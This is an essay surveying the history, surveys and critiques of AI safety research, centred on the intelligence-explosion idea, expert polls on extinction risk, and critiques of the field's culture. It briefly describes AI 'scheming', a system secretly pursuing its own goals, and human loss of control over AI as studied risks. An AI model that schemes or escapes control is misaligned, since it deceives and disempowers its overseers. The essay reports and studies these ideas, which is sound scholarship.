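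The two literatures also share concerns about systems nobody can explain, unreliable tests, malicious use and weak governance. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh converted each abstract into a list of numbers representing its meaning and found that the fields were growing more alike, mainly because safety papers were becoming more like ethics papers. They caution that AI writing tools may be making all abstracts sound the same.

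### Counting an idea that papers do not name

Nobody seems to have published a count of how often this literature uses "singularity" or "intelligence explosion", or how often it cites Good or Vinge. The ranking by Jehn and colleagues comes closest to such a count for Bostrom. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh have made their annotations public, so anyone could at least count the papers they filed under recursive self-improvement.

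Such a count could easily be too low, because people can drop a word and keep the idea, as Bostrom did in *Superintelligence*. In 2020 Alexey Turchin and David Denkenberger classified the catastrophic risks from AI by whether the system can improve itself and how long it has been doing so. Their classification recognisably uses Good's idea.

Counting all AI safety papers would instead overstate the influence of the singularity idea. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers, began partly as safety research, but companies now use it to make chatbots helpful. The genealogy's search found 1,777 preprints on it and related methods in 2025, up from 25 in 2021. Probably few of the researchers involved needed to believe in an intelligence explosion to do this work.

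Even a careful reader often couldn't tell from a single paper whether the researcher expects an intelligence explosion, and would have to ask. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", for example, asked how to stop a machine from causing damage as a side effect of its task. Roytburg and Miller connect the same problem to Bostrom's paperclip maximiser. A researcher could work on it to keep a machine from breaking a vase or to protect humanity from a superintelligence, and the abstract could be identical in either case.

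## What AI researchers say when asked about an intelligence explosion

Most AI researchers have never published anything about an intelligence explosion, but several groups have asked researchers for their views since 2008. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025, and their paper, *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, reports the most detailed recent answers.

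### Opinion in 2025 and 2026

Eleven of the 25 interviewees worked, or had worked, at a leading AI company. Nine were academics, and the rest came from other businesses and nonprofits. The interviewers specified in their definition that an intelligence explosion eventually no longer needs people. Only two interviewees clearly dismissed the idea of recursive self-improvement, and 20 named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI.

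In 16 of the interviews, people gave technical reasons to doubt explosive growth. Many mentioned limited computing power, and some limited data. Fifteen distinguished between coming up with good research ideas and carrying them out, and they often expected the ideas to be harder for AI. In the growth model discussed earlier, most of them accepted the feedback loop but disagreed about whether r would be above 1.

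The clearest divide was between researchers at companies and those at universities. Company researchers mostly saw a clear path to automated AI research, and said their managers encouraged them to discuss it. One defended the word "singularity", which people mock, and called it "an event horizon", Vinge's old image. A PhD student said that anyone who raised the subject at a university risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". To explain the gap, interviewees said that company researchers have watched progress at first hand, that people who already believe in an explosion are more likely to join these companies, and that the companies gain from making large promises to investors. The interviews can't show how much each of these contributes.

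The 25 interviewees are also far from a random sample. Field and colleagues invited 182 people. They found some by searching for papers with phrases such as "intelligence explosion", and others through workshops (including one on self-improving models), personal contacts and a training programme for AI safety researchers. The sample therefore can't show that 80% of AI researchers consider automated research an urgent risk, and Field and colleagues do not claim that it does. Interviews are more useful for learning why people disagree than for estimating how many hold each view.

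Two documents from 2026 show that prominent researchers now publicly take the idea of an intelligence explosion seriously. In July, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement warning of "a real risk" that automated research could speed up AI beyond anyone's ability to understand or control it. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of setting the pace. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, signed the statement, and in September he co-wrote *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) with Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Microsoft's Eric Horvitz and others. The number of signatures suggests that researchers at these companies can talk about an intelligence explosion without looking like cranks, though it doesn't measure average opinion, because a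 petition counts only the people who agree with it.

Recent surveys of larger groups have asked less directly about an intelligence explosion. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports that more than half of the AI researchers in a survey favoured slowing or stopping development of the most advanced AI. This is an opinion about policy, which people can hold because they worry about jobs or hacking rather than an intelligence explosion.

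A team at University College London (UCL) surveyed over 4,000 AI researchers and reached a more reassuring conclusion in 2025. In *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, Karanam answers her title question with "Our survey suggests not". One of the team's questions asked respondents to name their single greatest worry. Someone who thinks AI has a 5% chance of ending humanity might still name misinformation, which is already happening. The UCL result is therefore compatible with surveys in which researchers give extinction a substantial probability.

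### The first polls and a sceptical panel

The oldest of these surveys covered people who already studied catastrophes. *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) asked participants at the 2008 Oxford conference on catastrophic risks to guess the chance of various disasters before 2100. The median estimate was 19% for human extinction from all causes and 5% for extinction by superintelligent AI, the same as for weapons made with molecular nanotechnology.

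| Cause | At least 1 million dead | At least 1 billion dead | Human extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superintelligent AI | 10% | 5% | 5% |
| All nuclear wars | 30% | 10% | 1% |
| The worst engineered pandemic | 30% | 10% | 2% |

The participants seem to have thought that a superintelligence able to kill a billion people would probably kill everyone, whereas a nuclear war or a pandemic would usually leave survivors. That fits the argument from an intelligence explosion. Sandberg and Bostrom advised readers to take the results "with a grain of salt". For example, they had left out blank answers, some of which may have meant zero.

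Mainstream AI researchers were far more doubtful at the time. In 2008 Horvitz, then president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), set up a panel of leading researchers to consider the field's long-term future. The panel met at Asilomar, California, in February 2009. In their interim report that August, the chairs described "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion, a coming singularity and a large-scale loss of control. They suggested explaining to the public why scientists thought such radical outcomes unlikely, but also wanted more research on how to predict and verify the behaviour of complex systems. The panel did not publish a vote, so we can't tell how many members disagreed. Seventeen years later Horvitz co-authored the paper with Chan and Winter.

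*Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016) reports a survey that Vincent Müller and Bostrom ran in 2012 and 2013. They asked people to suppose that machines could do most human professions at least as well as a typical person, and to estimate how soon machines would then greatly surpass every human in most professions. The median respondent gave a 10% chance that this would happen within two years of that point and a 75% chance within 30.

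Müller and Bostrom wrote to 549 people in four groups, and 170 replied. People who had attended conferences on artificial general intelligence gave a median of 90% for superintelligence within 30 years, while those on a list of the 100 most-cited AI authors gave 50%. The conference group's average estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe was 24%, compared with 8% for the most-cited authors. Fisher and Severini point out that about 68% of the respondents came from conferences that the pollsters themselves had organised. The overall figures therefore mostly describe people who had chosen to spend a few days discussing the subject. The most-cited authors' answers are a better guide to opinion in the field, but only 29 of them replied.

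Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI, tried to correct this picture in 2016 by asking the AAAI's fellows, an honorary group of senior researchers, when they expected superintelligence in Bostrom's sense to arrive. Of the 193 fellows, 80 replied. None expected it within ten years, 7.5% expected it in 10 to 25 years, 67.5% expected it in more than 25 years, and 25% said it would never arrive. *MIT Technology Review* published his article as "No, the Experts Don't Think Superintelligent AI Is a Threat to Humanity". But Etzioni hadn't asked whether superintelligence would be dangerous, and three-quarters of those who replied expected it eventually.

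### The explosion argument in front of machine-learning authors

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has put the argument to much larger groups. For its 2016 survey it wrote to 1,634 people who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences, and 352 (21%) replied. In 2022 it surveyed researchers from the same conferences and got 738 replies, a response rate of 17%. In 2023 it added three more conferences and a journal, wrote to about 20,000 people, and got 2,778 replies, a response rate of 15%.

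The survey asks people to consider a world in which AI does nearly all research and development, so that better AI speeds up technological progress, including progress in AI. According to the argument, this feedback loop could make technological progress "more than an order of magnitude faster" in less than five years. Respondents then say how likely it is that the argument is "broadly correct". Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017), in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, give the share for each answer in 2016:

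| Chance that the argument is broadly correct | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Quite likely (81–100%) | 12% |
| Likely (61–80%) | 17% |
| About even (41–60%) | 21% |
| Unlikely (21–40%) | 24% |
| Quite unlikely (0–20%) | 26% |

In 2016, 29% of respondents thought the argument for an intelligence explosion was probably right and 50% thought it was probably wrong. AI Impacts gives the median answer as "about even", but only barely, since half of the respondents chose a lower answer. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports that the median was again an even chance in 2022 and 2023. Its 2024 preprint calls the results "remarkably stable". However, each answer covers about 20 percentage points, so a moderate shift in opinion could leave the median unchanged.

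AI Impacts also asked about the period after "high-level machine intelligence", its term for unaided machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The median answers hardly changed either.

| Question | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global technological progress dramatically faster within 2 years | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| The same within 30 years | 80% | 80% | 80% |
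| AI vastly better than humans at all professions within 2 years | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| The same within 30 years | 50% | 60% | 60% |

The median machine-learning author gives only a 10% chance that AI will be vastly better than people within two years of reaching high-level machine intelligence, and so does not share Bostrom's expectation of a takeoff within a few years. But most expect much faster technological progress within a generation, and half think the idea of an intelligence explosion has at least an even chance of being right. Grace and colleagues conclude that the median participant did not expect an intelligence explosion but gave "substantial credence" to the possibility.

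The argument is that the feedback loop "could" speed up progress tenfold, so a respondent may agree with it without expecting the speedup to happen. It also concerns technology in general and does not mention superintelligence or danger.

### Four ways of asking about extinction

Small changes in wording can matter a lot, as the questions about extinction show. In 2023 every respondent estimated how likely the long-run effect of high-level machine intelligence was to be "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". AI Impacts also randomly assigned each respondent one of three versions of a more specific question, all of which asked about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

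| What the question asked about | Median | Share answering 10% or more |
|---|---|---|
| An extremely bad long-run outcome | 5% | 38% |
| Extinction or disempowerment caused by future AI advances | 5% | 47% |
| The same within the next 100 years | 5% | 41% |
| The same because humans cannot control advanced AI | 10% | 51% |

The median estimate for extinction from losing control of AI was twice the median for extinction from AI advances in general. The first can't be more likely than the second, because losing control is only one way AI advances could cause extinction. Each person saw only one version of the question, so no individual contradicted themselves. The result was the same in 2022, and AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* describes the higher figure as "weirdly more" than the general one.

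Much of the difference comes from rounding. People tend to answer 5% or 10% rather than 7%, so the median jumps from 5% to 10% once half of the respondents answer 10% or more. For extinction in general, 47% did so, and for loss of control 51% did, so a gap of four percentage points was enough to double the median. There may also be a real effect, since people often find an event more likely after hearing how it could happen.

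Ezra Karger and colleagues found a far larger effect when they asked American college graduates about extinction from AI in two ways. Some first saw examples of rare events, such as the 1-in-300,000 chance of dying from a lightning strike, and answered in the form "1 in X". Their estimates were almost a million times lower than those of people who answered in percentages. Nobody has tested whether AI researchers would change their answers as much, but a median of 5% is plainly not a measurement in the way a response rate is.

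It is also unclear what respondents were imagining. Katja Grace, who has led all the AI Impacts surveys, admits in *FAQ: Expert Survey on Progress in AI methodology* that they may have been thinking mostly of severe disempowerment or other terrible outcomes, and may have considered literal extinction unlikely.

### Who replied, and what their forecasts are worth

About 85% of the people AI Impacts contacted in 2023 did not take part. If people who worry about AI were more likely to reply, the results would exaggerate the field's concern. Some people did refuse because of the subject, including Thomas Dietterich, a former AAAI president, who declined after reading the questions. He told Scientific American, for its article *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, that many of the questions took an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective".

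AI Impacts had tried to avoid this problem. Its invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress" and offered $50 for taking part. Of those who answered at least one question, 95% reached the end, which means few of them quit in protest at the questions about extinction. The UCL survey had a response rate of about 4%, according to Grace.

Grace's best evidence comes from respondents who had thought "a little" or "very little" about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. Their median estimate for the probability of extinction or disempowerment was 5%, the same as for the whole sample. Only about 10% of all respondents called these effects a particular interest of theirs, so committed believers can't account for the result. However, this also means that much of the sample was giving an opinion on something they had seldom considered. The same is probably true of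 the explosion argument, which respondents read in a few sentences during a survey that took about 15 minutes.

AI Impacts, which ran the surveys, has ties to the AI safety field. Its surveys were paid for by Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, the two largest private funders in the count of AI safety grants, and some invitations in 2022 carried the logo of MIRI or the Future of Humanity Institute. Grace replies that much of the money went to respondents to reduce bias, and that invitations with different logos got similar response rates. Independent results would be more convincing. In 2019 Baobao Zhang and colleagues asked authors from the two conferences used in the 2016 survey how likely an extremely bad outcome was. The median answer from the 524 who replied was 2%, compared with 5% in all three of AI Impacts' surveys.

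The researchers' forecasts are also unstable. In 2016, respondents to AI Impacts' survey gave even odds of high-level machine intelligence by 2061. That date was 2060 in the 2022 survey and 2047 in the 2023 survey. When the 2023 survey asked about machines doing every job instead of every task, the date was 2116, even though jobs consist of tasks. Some forecasts have already turned out wrong. In 2016, respondents expected AI to write good high-school essays by 2026, but ChatGPT was doing so within about six years.

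In 2022, Karger and colleagues asked 88 "superforecasters", people who had done unusually well in forecasting tournaments, how likely AI was to cause human extinction by 2100. Their median answer was 0.38%, compared with 3% for AI experts. But superforecasters earned their reputation on questions whose outcomes were known within months or a few years, and nobody has a record of forecasting extinctions.

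A forecaster's record on dates is also of little use in judging the explosion argument, which concerns what would happen once AI does the research. Someone could be right about that even if they were decades out on when it would begin. METR (2025) and the Forecasting Research Institute tried a question that could be settled sooner. They asked 8 specialists in forecasting AI and 10 superforecasters to suppose that AI matches top human researchers on various AI research tasks by 2027, and to estimate the chance that AI progress then becomes more than three times faster. Eighteen people are too few to represent a field, but events could at least show which of them were right.

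Even a careful survey of people who had thought hard about an intelligence explosion would show how credible they find the idea, not whether it is true. People don't learn from training neural networks how returns to research change when the number of researchers grows a thousandfold.

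## Interviews, critical histories and the dispute over the field's origins

Surveys record what AI researchers believe but seldom how they came to believe it. Sociologists, philosophers and historians have tried to find out by reading the field's texts, watching its forums and talking to its members. Most agree that the singularity circles of the 1990s influenced research on AI risk, but they disagree about how much of that influence remains and whether it discredits the research.

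### How a community decides what it knows

An "epistemic culture" is the set of habits and institutions through which a group of experts produces knowledge and decides what to trust. The sociologist Karin Knorr Cetina developed the idea by comparing particle physicists with molecular biologists, who convinced themselves of results in quite different ways. In "Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety" (2024), Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues apply the idea to AI safety, arguing that overlapping groups interested in effective altruism, longtermism and existential risk have merged into one community with its own values and methods, and that four activities hold it together.

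One is online community-building, through web forums and career advice. Ahmed and colleagues imagine a computer science student who joins a university group, reads *Superintelligence*, finds the forums, and takes a job building language models while reading about how to make them safer. Forecasting turns the community's worries into numbers, such as a predicted year for the arrival of AGI, which donors and officials can act on more easily. Research papers translate moral concerns into technical problems. Prize competitions pay people, including newcomers, to work on questions the sponsors have chosen. In 2022, for example, Sam Bankman-Fried's Future Fund offered up to $1.5 million for work that would change its views on the risks of AI.

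These activities reinforce each other. A forecast that AGI is ten years away gives people a reason to change careers, and those who do go on to write papers and forecasts. According to *The Epistemic Culture of AI Safety*, Princeton CITP's notice for a talk about the study, members have also spread through companies, universities and policy organisations, which gives them a lasting influence on how the world discusses AI.

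Ahmed and colleagues explain how the community keeps going better than they explain where it came from. They list effective altruism, longtermism and existential risk as its foundational ideas, so the singularity comes in only indirectly, through the people who first wrote about existential risk. They also decided not to study AI ethics researchers in depth, which makes it hard to tell which habits are peculiar to AI safety and which are shared with other fields, as circulating drafts and relying on reputation are with economics.

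The study also raised the concern that a close-knit community could become a monoculture, in which people who trust each other stop noticing the mistakes they share. As a remedy, *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) proposes a code of conduct that would require researchers to publish their materials and disclose how they had tested their own results for flaws, so that strangers could challenge those results.

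People who study the field often belong to it. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026), which combines a survey of experts with interviews, is unusually open about this. Its researchers state that they are all academics in computer or information science and that three also work on technical AI safety.

### Rival starting points

Historians of the field disagree about where its history begins. Roytburg and Miller start with the philosophical worries of Bostrom and Yudkowsky, which "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" later turned into a technical agenda. Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* goes back to Norbert Wiener, who wrote in 1960 of a coming "dominance of the machine". If the field began with Wiener, it grew out of cybernetics, with little influence from Vinge.

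The fullest history is by Beard and Torres (2024), in *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life*. They begin with the idea of extinction, whose early history did not depend on thinking machines. Most naturalists did not believe that species could die out until Georges Cuvier studied the bones of mammoths and mastodons around 1800. Darwin then made humans part of nature, and so subject to the same fate. Scientists agreed only in the second half of the twentieth century that anything quicker than the slow running-down of the universe could kill everyone. Bertrand Russell and Albert Einstein warned in their 1955 manifesto that hydrogen bombs might end the human race, and in the 1980s Carl Sagan and others calculated that soot from burning cities could block out the sun.

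Beard and Torres date the unified field to Bostrom's 2002 paper and divide its later history into three research paradigms, which they call waves.

| | Transhumanist wave, from 2002 | Longtermist wave, after 2009 | Systems wave, from about 2014 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What researchers value | A vast, technologically advanced posthuman future | The most good over the long term, in whatever form | Several ethical views side by side |
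| What counts as an existential catastrophe | Permanently failing to fulfil humanity's potential | Losing a large fraction of the future's expected value | No agreed definition |
| Main method | Trace each danger from its cause to the disaster | Compare problems by importance, neglect and tractability, and put probabilities on them | Study how weaknesses in food, trade, politics and nature combine |

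The methods differ in how they would analyze a volcanic eruption. Someone using the transhumanist wave's method traces the steps from ash to darkness to famine and looks for one that could be prevented. A systems researcher also asks why the world's food supply is so fragile that one eruption could ruin it. Kasirzadeh's scenario of accumulating harms from AI fits the systems wave well.

Bostrom's definition of an existential catastrophe required permanent harm. Researchers in the longtermist wave changed the definition because of cases like a world dictatorship that eventually falls. If the regime has an even chance of lasting forever when it arises, its arrival destroys about half of the future's expected value. It therefore counts as an existential catastrophe under the newer definition, even if people overthrow it a century later.

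This wave also changed the reasons for working on AI. Effective altruists had no prior commitment to transhumanism. According to Beard and Torres, many chose AI because few people were working on it and progress seemed possible, not necessarily because they thought it was the most likely way for humanity to end. Someone could accept this reasoning while giving an intelligence explosion only a modest chance. If their account is right, the field began to depend less on Good's idea around 2010, when the new movement's money and recruits arrived.

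Beard and Torres warn that the waves are not separate social groups and did not replace each other. Many people moved between them without feeling they had changed their minds. Beard and Torres's history stops in 2020. Like the genealogy of AI safety, it dates Yudkowsky's institute to 2005, which makes the field look more academic in origin than it was. Beard works at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, whose researchers have contributed a good deal to the systems wave.

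"Transhumanist" is a loose description. *“Staring into the Singularity” and Other Posthuman Tales* (Taillandier, 2021), named after Yudkowsky's essay, examined mainly American writing since the 1960s on cryonics (freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them), nanotechnology and superintelligence. Taillandier found three ideas of how a posthuman future might come about. In the "Promethean" version, free individuals remake themselves with technology. In the "spontaneous" version, nobody plans the future, and markets bring it about by putting scattered knowledge to use. In the "scalar" version, people reason about everyone's interests added together over a very long time.

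Taillandier interprets all three as attempts to rescue liberalism after the Second World War. The scalar version closely resembles Bostrom's calculation of future lives, while the spontaneous one fits the Extropians, who counted "spontaneous order" among their principles. Transhumanists who want markets to decide will disagree about whether to regulate AI with those who want a careful plan for the next billion years. Taillandier sets texts in their political context, which can reveal such differences but can't show how many AI researchers either version influenced.

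### Progress without the word "singularity"

Fisher and Severini call people who expect AGI to arrive soon and change everything "transformationalists", and divide them into strong ones, who think this is inevitable, and weak ones, who think it likely. They count Vinge and Kurzweil as strong and Bostrom as weak, because in 2009 Bostrom made the outcome depend on technological trends continuing and on superintelligence being possible at all. Fisher and Severini argue that the weak version still relies on the strong one's assumptions about historical progress, even though its supporters have stopped using the word "singularity".

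Fisher and Severini's main example is *Superintelligence*. In it, Bostrom set aside Vinge's and Kurzweil's arguments about timing and relied on surveys of experts, from which he concluded that human-level machines would probably arrive by mid-century. But Fisher and Severini think many of those experts had probably absorbed singularitarian ideas. If so, the surveys made the old assumption look like scientific opinion.

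The survey results allow a partial test of Fisher and Severini's suspicion. Participants in conferences on artificial general intelligence, the group closest to the singularity circles, gave a median date of 2040 for a 50% chance of human-level machines. The most-cited AI authors gave 2050, so Bostrom could have dropped the conference participants and still written "by mid-century". But the conference group was far more confident that superintelligence would follow. The suspicion therefore seems largely wrong about the date and more plausible about the step to superintelligence. This conclusion is uncertain because few of the most-cited authors replied and nobody asked what they had been reading.

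Bostrom's definition of existential risk is better evidence for their thesis than his surveys. In his 2013 paper, he counts it as an existential catastrophe if humanity never reaches "technological maturity", which means close to the greatest feasible control over nature. This definition gives history a proper destination but does not predict that humanity will reach it. It therefore keeps Kurzweil's belief about where progress ought to lead, without his certainty that it will lead there.

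The certainty is easier to find among people who run AI companies. Fisher and Severini cite Sam Altman's 2021 essay "Moore's Law for Everything", which calls the coming change "unstoppable", and *The Coming Wave* (2023) by DeepMind co-founder Mustafa Suleyman. Suleyman distances himself from the idea of a singularity but, on their reading, treats technology as a force with a will of its own. *The Compulsory Imaginary* (2026) finds a similar pattern in two essays on AGI. One of them divides human history into named ages, which makes the next age seem to follow automatically instead of being something that particular companies and investors decided to build.

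Sceptics depend on theories of history too. Theodore Modis, whose data Kurzweil used, has long argued that the curves that look exponential are the middle of S-shaped ones that will level off. In 2005 he fitted such a curve to American internet use and expected it to settle at about 72%. Internet use has since passed 90%. Modis had called the forecast notional, but the case illustrates how hard it is to tell from the early part of a curve where it will level off.

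### The "techno-utopian approach"

In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp (2024) object more to the values behind the research than to its forecasts. Both had worked in the field, Carla Zoe Cremer at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and Luke Kemp at its Cambridge counterpart. They call the field's original and still dominant outlook a "techno-utopian approach" that combines transhumanism, strong longtermism and total utilitarianism. Total utilitarianism holds that the best world is the one with the most total well-being, which adding happy people would increase.

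Cremer and Kemp show that, because Bostrom's definition builds in these values, it would count another billion years of fair and sustainable life on Earth without much new technology as an existential catastrophe. This would put such a future in the same general category as a nuclear war that kills everyone next year. They suspect that few people would agree. In one survey, fewer than a quarter of philosophers favoured consequentialism, the family of theories that includes utilitarianism. In a 2007 survey of the World Transhumanist Association, 90% of respondents were men.

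Cremer and Kemp accept that an unpopular view may be correct. They object that a small and unusual group has gained influence over decisions that affect everyone, and that its advice could itself do harm, a danger they call "response risk". For example, a government convinced that the whole future is at stake might accept surveillance or military action that it would otherwise reject. They want researchers to study how catastrophes happen separately from how bad extinction would be, and to let the public deliberate on which risks are worth taking.

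Cremer and Kemp reject the defence that these scholars merely explore ideas. They argue that the scholars seek influence and have found it. They point out that Boris Johnson, as prime minister, cited the philosopher Toby Ord, and that a report by the UN Secretary-General mentioned existential risks.

People can fear extinction without holding any of these values. Beard and Torres observe that every mainstream ethical theory seems to condemn causing human extinction. The argument from an intelligence explosion to catastrophe has seven premises, none of which is about posthumans or the number of future lives. Cremer and Kemp concede that many moral views give reasons to worry about extinction, but deny that those views support strong longtermism. Their objection, if correct, affects how much people alive today should give up to reduce a small risk, and whether a future without superintelligence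 would be a loss at all, but not how dangerous I. J. Good's ultraintelligent machine would be.

### TESCREAL and a reply to it

The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile P. Torres, a former longtermist, make a harsher criticism. They coined the acronym TESCREAL while Torres was editing a series on eugenics for the news site Truthdig. It stands for transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, Rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Cosmism here means the hope of spreading through space and creating new kinds of minds, and Rationalism means the community around Yudkowsky's blog LessWrong.

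In "The TESCREAL Bundle" (*First Monday*, 2024), Gebru and Torres argue that these seven movements form one tradition, which comes from twentieth-century Anglo-American eugenics and supplies much of the motive for building AGI. They say that racist, sexist and ableist attitudes persist in this tradition, and that companies use the language of "safety" to avoid answering for the harm their systems already do. They want researchers to give up on AGI and build systems for well-defined tasks, which people can test for safety.

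*Whose Safety?* (2026) extends the argument, contending that the "humanity" AI safety is meant to save leaves out Black and other marginalised people, and that fear of an apocalypse has spurred people to try to build AGI first. *Views on AI aren't binary* (2023) describes a related charge from AI ethics researchers, who say that wealthy and powerful people worry about extinction because it is one of the few harms from AI likely to affect them.

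Some of the history is well documented. Julian Huxley, the biologist who popularised the word "transhumanism" in 1957, became president of Britain's Eugenics Society two years later. The Extropians' mailing list brought together many people who later worked on existential risk, and Bostrom sent his racist email of 1996 to that list. But tracing ideas back to Huxley doesn't show what AI researchers think today. That would require evidence about the researchers themselves, such as surveys of their attitudes or records of whom they hire. Globaia, which has published a guide to the paper, stresses that the paper's claim is about the ideologies, and that many people working on AI do not know how close they are to those ideologies.

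The best-known reply is Brennan's essay *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, published in *Asterisk*, a magazine with funding from Open Philanthropy. Brennan grants that the label describes something real. Yudkowsky wants to halt AI research and the investor Marc Andreessen wants to speed it up, but both assume that human minds are not unique and that AI will largely determine the future. Brennan compares this to a medieval peasant noticing that Republicans and Democrats both take elections for granted. But Brennan argues that it is a mistake to assume anyone who accepts one of the seven beliefs accepts them all. Many effective altruists, for example, worry about AI but have no wish to become posthuman.

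Brennan also defends caring about future people, because the usual case for limiting climate change depends on it. Longtermists worry more about AI than about the climate because they consider AI more likely to cause extinction. "The philosophy doesn't really enter into it," Brennan writes. Brennan is right that the central disagreement is about how likely AI is to cause extinction, but the claim is too strong, since values determine how much weight to give a remote possibility. Torres has supported a moratorium on AI research, perhaps a permanent one. MIRI, which belongs to the tradition Torres condemns, has also supported a moratorium. They differ over what would come afterwards, since MIRI still hopes that humanity will one day build a superintelligence.

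The "bundle" explains the founding of DeepMind and OpenAI fairly well, but it explains Meta's spending less well, since the company's chief AI scientist did not share the fear of existential risk from AI.

### The comparison with religion

In a 2008 article called "Apocalyptic AI", Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, compared hopes for AI with end-times belief. Ancient Jewish and Christian apocalyptic writers expected a corrupt world to give way to a perfect one, in which the faithful would receive new bodies. Geraci found much the same pattern in Hans Moravec and Ray Kurzweil, who expected people to leave their bodies and live on in machines.

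The comparison with religion suits Kurzweil particularly well. He has called the Singularity our "destiny" and described the growth of order as the purpose of the universe. When a documentary maker asked him whether God exists, he answered, "Not yet." Fisher and Severini list half a dozen critics, including Bostrom, who have accused him of arguing like a believer. The essayist Meghan O'Gieblyn has pointed to similarities between his ideas and those of Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, a French Jesuit who expected evolution to end in union with God.

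Gebru and Torres also apply the comparison to the pessimists, arguing that heaven and hell belong together. Torres has described the whole bundle as a new secular religion, invented by atheists who missed the purpose and hope that the old religions offered. Brennan replies that atheists have looked for meaning in improving the world since at least the *Humanist Manifesto* of 1933, and that if this makes a community religious, there is nothing wrong with religion.

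The history Torres wrote with Beard contains a better reply. They write that religious stories about the end of the world invariably end with humanity surviving, whether on Earth, in an afterlife or through rebirth. Existential risk is the opposite idea, that everyone could die from natural causes and nothing would follow. No god guarantees the outcome, so people have to work out the probabilities and try to change them. In this respect, Kurzweil's promise resembles the religious stories much more than Bostrom's warning does.

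A warning's resemblance to religious prophecy also doesn't show whether it is true or false. The scientists who warned of nuclear winter described a darkened sky and mass death, as the Book of Revelation does, but their case depended on physical models that others could check and revise. Warnings about AI should be judged by whether they have similar support. The closest equivalent so far is the growth models, in which the value of r is disputed.

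### When an idea's origin matters

Rejecting a claim because of where it came from is called the genetic fallacy. The chemist August Kekulé said he discovered the ring shape of the benzene molecule in a daydream about a snake seizing its own tail. Chemists accept the ring because it explains how benzene behaves, not because of the daydream, and the daydream gives them no reason to doubt it. Likewise, whether r is above or below 1 doesn't depend on Vinge's novels or Huxley's politics.

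People on every side of the AI debate commit this fallacy. *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* (Johnston, 2026) describes a wave of attacks that September on people who warn about AI. The attackers "followed the money" and decided that the warnings were a paid campaign. Johnston replies that industry insiders were promoting the attacks for their own reasons. He may well be right, but neither side's funding shows whether AI is dangerous.

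The origins of a claim matter more when people cannot check it for themselves. A voter who hears that a thousand researchers fear extinction needs to know whether they reached that view independently. If most of them took it from the same two books, their agreement is much weaker evidence than it seems. The study by Ahmed and colleagues is therefore useful even though it does not test any forecast.

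The history of a field also affects which problems it studies. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) start from a simple definition of AI safety as any research that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI. Work on biased lending software would qualify, but they argue that safety researchers often talk as if it did not, partly because those researchers describe their goal in terms of future catastrophes. Someone who came to AI through Wiener's worry about badly chosen purposes might have seen less of a boundary between work on bias and work on safety, because a biased lending program is also a machine pursuing the wrong purpose.

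Researchers who share a background can also leave their assumptions untested. In 2025 Christopher Summerfield and colleagues compared research on "scheming", in which an AI system secretly pursues its own goals, with attempts in the 1970s to teach apes sign language. Some of those ape researchers were fond of their animals and hoped for success, and they mistook the apes' imitation for grammar. Summerfield and colleagues take the risk of scheming seriously, but they worry that a small, close-knit group that already expects rogue AI will be too quick to see it, and they ask for stricter experiments. This is the right way to use a finding about a field's origins, as a guide to where errors might be, with evidence deciding whether they exist.

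### A field outside the universities

Much AI safety research now takes place in companies and nonprofits, outside the usual checks of academia. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* describes how this happened and the problems it causes. Transformer discloses that its main funder is Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), which also funds much of the research.

The distance came partly from the universities. David Krueger, a professor at the University of Montreal, recalls that until recently most academics thought the subject "very fringe". Naomi Saphra, who studies the inner workings of language models, compares their suspicion to how people feel when someone tries to recruit them to a religion. Fisher and Severini also blame the universities, where historians and social scientists ignored questions about the long-term future of technology and left them to people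 with no training in history or social science.

Researchers who expected AGI within a few years also thought academic publishing too slow. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing organisation Apollo Research, says that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which in this field is like three years elsewhere. Many safety researchers therefore post their results on LessWrong or the more selective AI Alignment Forum. To join the Forum, even people who work on alignment for a living must first earn the trust of existing members. When Krueger asked safety researchers outside universities why they did not publish in the usual places, one common answer was "All the people I want to talk to are already working with me."

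Ideas posted on forums get detailed criticism within days, while peer review in machine learning works poorly, with some overworked reviewers handing the job to ChatGPT. Many other machine-learning researchers also rely on preprints and social media. But the people who comment on a forum post tend to share its assumptions, and outsiders complain that newcomers reinvent methods that language researchers already had. Many of the people involved are friends or share the same few donors and employers, so it is hard to find a reviewer with no stake in the answer.

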